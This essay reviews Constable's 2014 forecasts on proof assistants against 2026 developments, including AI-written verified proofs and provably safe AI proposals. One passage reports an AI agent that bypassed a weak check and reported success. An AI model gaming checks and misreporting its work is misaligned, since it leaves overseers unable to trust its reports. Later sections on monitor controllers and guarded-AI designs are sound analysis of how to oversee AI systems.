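*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes the strongest claim about cost. It argues that verification is no longer an overhead, because AI produces so much work that nobody could use it without automatic checking. Its author, who went to Cornell in the 1990s to work on AI that writes software, spent evenings and weekends directing a group of AI agents to design a verified chip. The argument is plausible but rests on this one enthusiast's project.

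Writing proofs is also only part of the work, because people still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for the verification company Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Their company sells help with this work, but independent evidence also supports the point.

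*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. The proofs missed some defects. One encoder was correct for only one of its possible settings, and a key-derivation function passed every check with parts in the wrong order. An agent also bypassed a weak check and reported success. The developers needed test data, trials against other software and people reading the specifications to catch such mistakes.

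Even a good specification can leave out most of what a user wants. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression library with a proof that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the exact original. This property is essential, but a program that did not compress anything would have it too.

The work needed to write a proof has therefore fallen sharply since 2014, while the work needed to determine what to prove has fallen much less. Constable expected machine learning to make proof assistants more effective, but he did not connect this to his forecast on cost. That improvement ended the conditions the forecast described.

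### Cyber warfare, teaching and shared projects

Constable predicted that formal tools would improve both offensive and defensive cyber weapons. He thought cost would matter less for these weapons, since it has "rarely been the decisive factor" in war. His evidence for the offensive side was the computer worm Stuxnet, which was apparently discovered because it had a bug.

Constable was not a neutral observer, because the US military was paying for his group's research. *Correct-by-Construction Attack-Tolerant Systems* (2015), a Cornell project report, lists "advanced systems and methods for cyber-warfare" among its aims.

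The defensive half came true in a US military research programme. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, made test flights with seL4 on its mission computer. Klein and colleagues report that professional attackers, given full control of a Linux system running on top of the kernel, could not break out and affect the rest of the computer. The same attackers had succeeded against earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. By 2026 the case for defence was stronger still, and Anthropic says it works on proofs because AI finds and exploits bugs so easily. The offensive half is hard to check, because governments rarely disclose how they build such weapons.

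Constable expected proof assistants to appear in large online courses within five years, and in select colleges and top high schools. He gave no numbers, so a handful of courses would make the forecast correct, and it is a poor test of his judgment. He did name one tool, Coq, which he thought had a chance of wide adoption in universities. He did not mention Lean, but he said new systems would emerge. SF-Tensor and &Truth both use Lean, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their xv6 proof from Coq to Lean.

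He also predicted that research teams around the world would work together through shared proof assistants, both on theoretical problems and on whole software systems. This has happened in mathematics. In the Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao started in 2024, volunteers used Lean to settle about 22 million questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. Because Lean checks each contribution, the volunteers did not have to know or trust each other. Verified software has recently moved toward having one or two researchers direct a team of AI agents instead.

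## Could these methods make AI systems trustworthy?

Constable told MIRI that correct-by-construction methods already applied to AI, by which he meant systems like proof assistants. These use automated reasoning, which began as a branch of AI research. One of the earliest, the Boyer-Moore prover, came out of the AI department at Edinburgh University. Constable saw less point in proving things about machine learning.

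### Checking Nuprl's rules in Coq

A proof assistant accepts a proof if every step follows one of its rules. One bad rule can be enough to let someone prove that 0 = 1, and from that anything else, including the correctness of a broken program. Anand and Rahli (2014) admit in *Towards a formally verified proof assistant* that the developers of the proof assistant Nuprl at least once added an inconsistent rule "even after extensive discussions regarding its validity". They also mention a bug in Agda, another proof assistant, that led to a proof of a false statement.

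Abhishek Anand and Vincent Rahli, the two colleagues Constable had in mind, checked Nuprl's rules by first describing Nuprl's programs, and how they run, inside Coq. They then gave every Nuprl type an exact meaning by stating which programs belong to it and which of those count as equal. For example, "double n" and "add n to itself" are equal as functions on whole numbers because they always give equal results for equal inputs. Finally, they proved in Coq, for each rule, that if its premises are true under these meanings, so is its conclusion.

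By 2014 they had done this for over 70 rules. A Nuprl proof is a tree of rule applications, so if every rule preserves truth, the statement at the root must be true. Under the meanings Anand and Rahli chose, 0 = 1 is a type with no members, and a proof of it would have to be a member. These rules therefore cannot prove 0 = 1, provided Coq is consistent.

Having Nuprl check itself cannot remove that last condition, because a logic this rich cannot define its own notion of truth, as the logician Alfred Tarski showed. Anand and Rahli thought that using a second system would catch more mistakes if the two were not too closely related. They found at least one minor mistake in an earlier extension of Nuprl and fixed it with help from the extension's author.

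The Nuprl software must also be trusted, because the check covers the rules but not the code that applies them. That code may not match the rules. For example, a published model of Coq's logic implied that a certain axiom was safe to add, but the axiom turned out to be inconsistent with Coq, apparently because the software accepted some definitions that the model did not allow. Other teams were already verifying provers down to machine code. Anand and Rahli built a small tool in Coq that could re-check Nuprl proofs, but they had not yet automated the translation of proofs into it.

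The project continued after the interview. *Nuprl's Inductive Logical Forms* (Bickford, Constable and colleagues, 2015) listed more rules that the group had proved correct, and *FOM comment*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, reported a total of over a hundred by January 2016. *A Verified Theorem Prover Backend Supported by a Monotonic Library* (2018) extended the model to Nuprl's library and proved that the library stays valid under its standard operations.

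All this supports Constable's "clear yes", but Nuprl was a favourable case. In his 1987 doctoral thesis, Stuart Allen had worked out what its types mean, so Anand and Rahli knew exactly what they had to prove. A trained neural network comes with no such account of what it is supposed to do.

### Turning proofs into English

Constable said the test of a machine learning algorithm is "more empirical", in that it depends on whether the algorithm performs well. His example came from attempts to make Nuprl proofs readable for people who do not know the notation.

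In *Verbalization of High-Level Formal Proofs* (1999), Holland-Minkley, Barzilay and Constable asked nine people to put Nuprl proofs into English, which produced 52 texts. In 64% of the matches between the proofs and the texts, one Nuprl step corresponded to exactly one sentence. The team sorted the steps into ten kinds, such as a split into cases or a contradiction, and hand-wrote rules for a program to recognise and word each kind. They ran the program on 37 proofs about whole numbers and judged the English accurate and readable every time, without an outside assessment.

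They also found a way to handle a phrase mathematicians often use, "the second case is similar". Nuprl can try to rerun the reasoning from the first case on the second. If the program uses the phrase only when this works, it may miss some similar cases but will never apply the phrase to cases that are not similar.

In 2002, Barzilay and Lee replaced the hand-written wording with wording that a program learned from examples (*Bootstrapping Lexical Choice via Multiple-Sequence Alignment*). The program lined up several people's versions of the same step, using a technique from biology for comparing proteins, and looked for what they had in common. In one step, a and b are both assumed to be 0, and the goal is to prove that a × b = 0. One person wrote out the formula, another wrote "their product" and a third left out the goal. Together, the versions made clear which words matched which part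 of the step, though no single version did.

Barzilay and Lee tested the program on 20 new proofs. For more than half of them, most of the 11 judges preferred the learned wording to the hand-written one. An expert in formal logic judged all 20 learned texts faithful to the original proofs, and 17 of the 20 hand-written ones. The learned system did better on both measures, although nobody had proved anything about it.

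This is good enough for a reading aid, but 20 texts are too few for anything critical. If one text in ten were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about 12% of the time. Constable said that if a translation had to be right, he would try to capture the meaning of the English version and compare it with the original mathematics. Even then, he would probably not try to prove things about the learning algorithm.

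The difficulty is that a program has to read the English. If the English omits the condition that n must be positive, the program might add it because textbooks usually do. The result would match the original proof, but the English could still mislead a human reader. Constable acknowledged that understanding mathematical English was a research problem in itself. In 2015, Bickford and colleagues still had "Translate to English explanations?" on their last slide.

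Proving properties of a trained network can sometimes make sense, as MIRI's interview with Armando Tacchella shows. Tacchella and Luca Pulina replaced a small network with a coarser version that works on ranges of numbers. Software then tried to prove that the coarse version's output always stays between two limits. If it does, so does the original network's. If the proof failed, they ran the original network on the suspect inputs. If its output broke the limits, they had found a fault. If not, the coarse version was too coarse, so they refined it and tried again.

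The proof covers every permitted input, but it establishes only a weak property. A network that controls a car's speed might provably keep it between 0 and 50 km/h and still set it to 50 with a child in the road. Tacchella did not expect correct-by-construction methods alone to make highly autonomous robots safe, and wanted to add monitors that check the robot as it runs.

### AI finds the proof and software checks it

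Third, Constable predicted that machine learning would guide the search for proofs and proof assistants would check them. He expected the assistants to learn from human experts how to handle parts of a proof on their own.

The best test so far is a problem about tables of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula grows to more than two billion billion terms. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut for the determinant, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none. This conjecture is called VP ≠ VNP.

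On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the conjecture. Lean had verified both, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that the Lean version of Anthropic's proof has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. One of Anthropic's internal Claude models found the result and wrote both the 70-page paper and the Lean proof.

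*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the exact results. For a table with n rows, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as e raised to a constant times (log n)^(4/3). OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since n^k equals e raised to k × log n, both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n. They are still far below the roughly 2^n operations of the best known method.

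Constable was right about the division of labour, but he expected machines only to learn subtasks from experts. An AI model has since settled a whole problem that experts had failed to solve for 47 years. He gave no date beyond "eventually", so his prediction can't be judged on timing.

The division of labour matters because people can rely on a proof without trusting, or even understanding, the system that found it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes receiving an AI-written proof of a theorem that Yuen had left open in 2016. About a month earlier, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem without much progress. Yuen presumed the proof was correct, partly because there was reportedly a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it.

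The proof checker Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in its file, which may differ from the one announced. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both said their AI models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Anthropic acknowledges in its paper that AI models, "not a mechanical check", compared its Lean proof with the printed one.

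This is Constable's translation problem again, since someone has to compare formal mathematics with English. The comparison is much less work than checking the whole proof, because a reader has to read only the final theorem and the definitions it uses. But the comparison still takes judgment, even in mathematics, where people state things unusually precisely.

### What if nobody can write the specification?

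Outside mathematics, the specification is often the hardest part. In a January 2014 conversation that MIRI (2014) published, Jacob Steinhardt said that researchers were already fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement, but that finding formal requirements that match what people intuitively want was much harder. He said few researchers worked on this problem because they knew it was hard and saw no good approach. Still, he named it first when Muehlhauser asked where he would send new talent.

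To specify the part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians, someone would have to define a pedestrian in terms of the pixels in a camera image, and nobody knows how to do that. Engineers can instead specify the whole car's behaviour, for example that it always keeps a certain distance from any object. This specification is easy to write, but a proof that the car meets it has to assume that the sensors detect the objects.

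Gerwin Klein raised a different objection with Muehlhauser. If a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, he said, then by definition nobody can verify that it is safe, because nobody knows what it will do. People would have to deal with it more like a person than a machine.

This is true if nobody can set limits on the system's behaviour in advance. But an action can also be unexpected in the weaker sense that nobody predicted it. Nobody predicted the steps of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, but Lean could still check them. Klein allowed that a system that does its own reasoning could be safe, if engineers can show that the reasoning is sound and explore its implications in the situations they expect.

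A rejected proof in mathematics also does no harm, whereas a machine in the physical world needs something safe to do when a check fails. Klein described a design in which a complex controller flies an aircraft while a simple, well-verified one monitors the flight. If the aircraft leaves its safe limits, the simple controller takes over and flies it home or lands it. Like Muehlhauser's idea of a small verified core, this design avoids verifying the whole system. Klein called it a good first step that would not work for everything.

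### Proposals for provably safe AI

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go much further, arguing that mathematical proof is the only path to AI that is both very powerful and reliably under control. They expect AI to do most of the work of finding proofs, which simple, trusted software can then check. They also hope that researchers can extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is much easier to verify.

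David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a more general plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. If certainty is out of reach, the proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm.

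The plan partly addresses Klein's concern, since the verifier only has to show that the AI's actions stay within limits, not predict them. Steinhardt's difficulty remains, because someone still has to write the specification. The plan also adds a second difficulty, because it needs a model of the world. Klein had told Muehlhauser that verifying a system may make little sense if the world around it is so random that even the best possible program would be right only half the time.

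In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call the Guaranteed Safe AI proposals "speculative", a judgment they kept in their June 2025 revision. Their background is in engineering critical systems such as aircraft, where the standard is typically less than one failure in a billion uses. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets this standard, since it would take about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident. Engineers therefore also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think such an understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment and cannot see in detail how it works.

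They would rather trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that guard it, much as Klein suggested. But they admit that a guard often needs AI itself, for example to detect other vehicles. A guard also needs a clear definition of what is unsafe, so their approach faces the specification problem too. They also accept that recovering from failures doesn't help when a single failure would be catastrophic and irreversible, the case that worries Tegmark and Omohundro most.

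Provable safety is still a proposal for AI that acts freely in the world. Of the three parts of the 2024 plan, proof has advanced the most. When Claude proved that software libraries would not crash, the model of the world was little more than an input file, and the specification was a single condition. An AI system that helped to run a hospital would need a far more detailed model and specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, which now seems right, but that does not solve the problems of describing a hospital and defining harm to a patient.

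Constable gave his interview years before these proposals, and his remark about checking a translation was about mathematics. It would be wrong to count him as a supporter or a critic of either plan.

### "Homo informatis"

Near the end of the interview, Constable speculated that some force of nature may have built mechanisms for spreading and preserving information into human genes. If so, he suggested, "Homo informatis" might be a better name for the species than Homo sapiens, since the wisdom has "not always been so manifest". He thought people had built proof assistants as partners for this side of themselves, and that there was "a chance" that nature would come to see more evolved proof assistants as part of the species.

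Constable offered this as a possibility for the very long term and gave no mechanism or date, so it can't really be tested. He did not say that proof assistants would become conscious, share human values or replace people, or that AI in general would be safe. Earlier in the interview, he described a partnership between a proof assistant and a "world class expert" who operates it. In 2026, another machine often writes the proofs in place of that expert.
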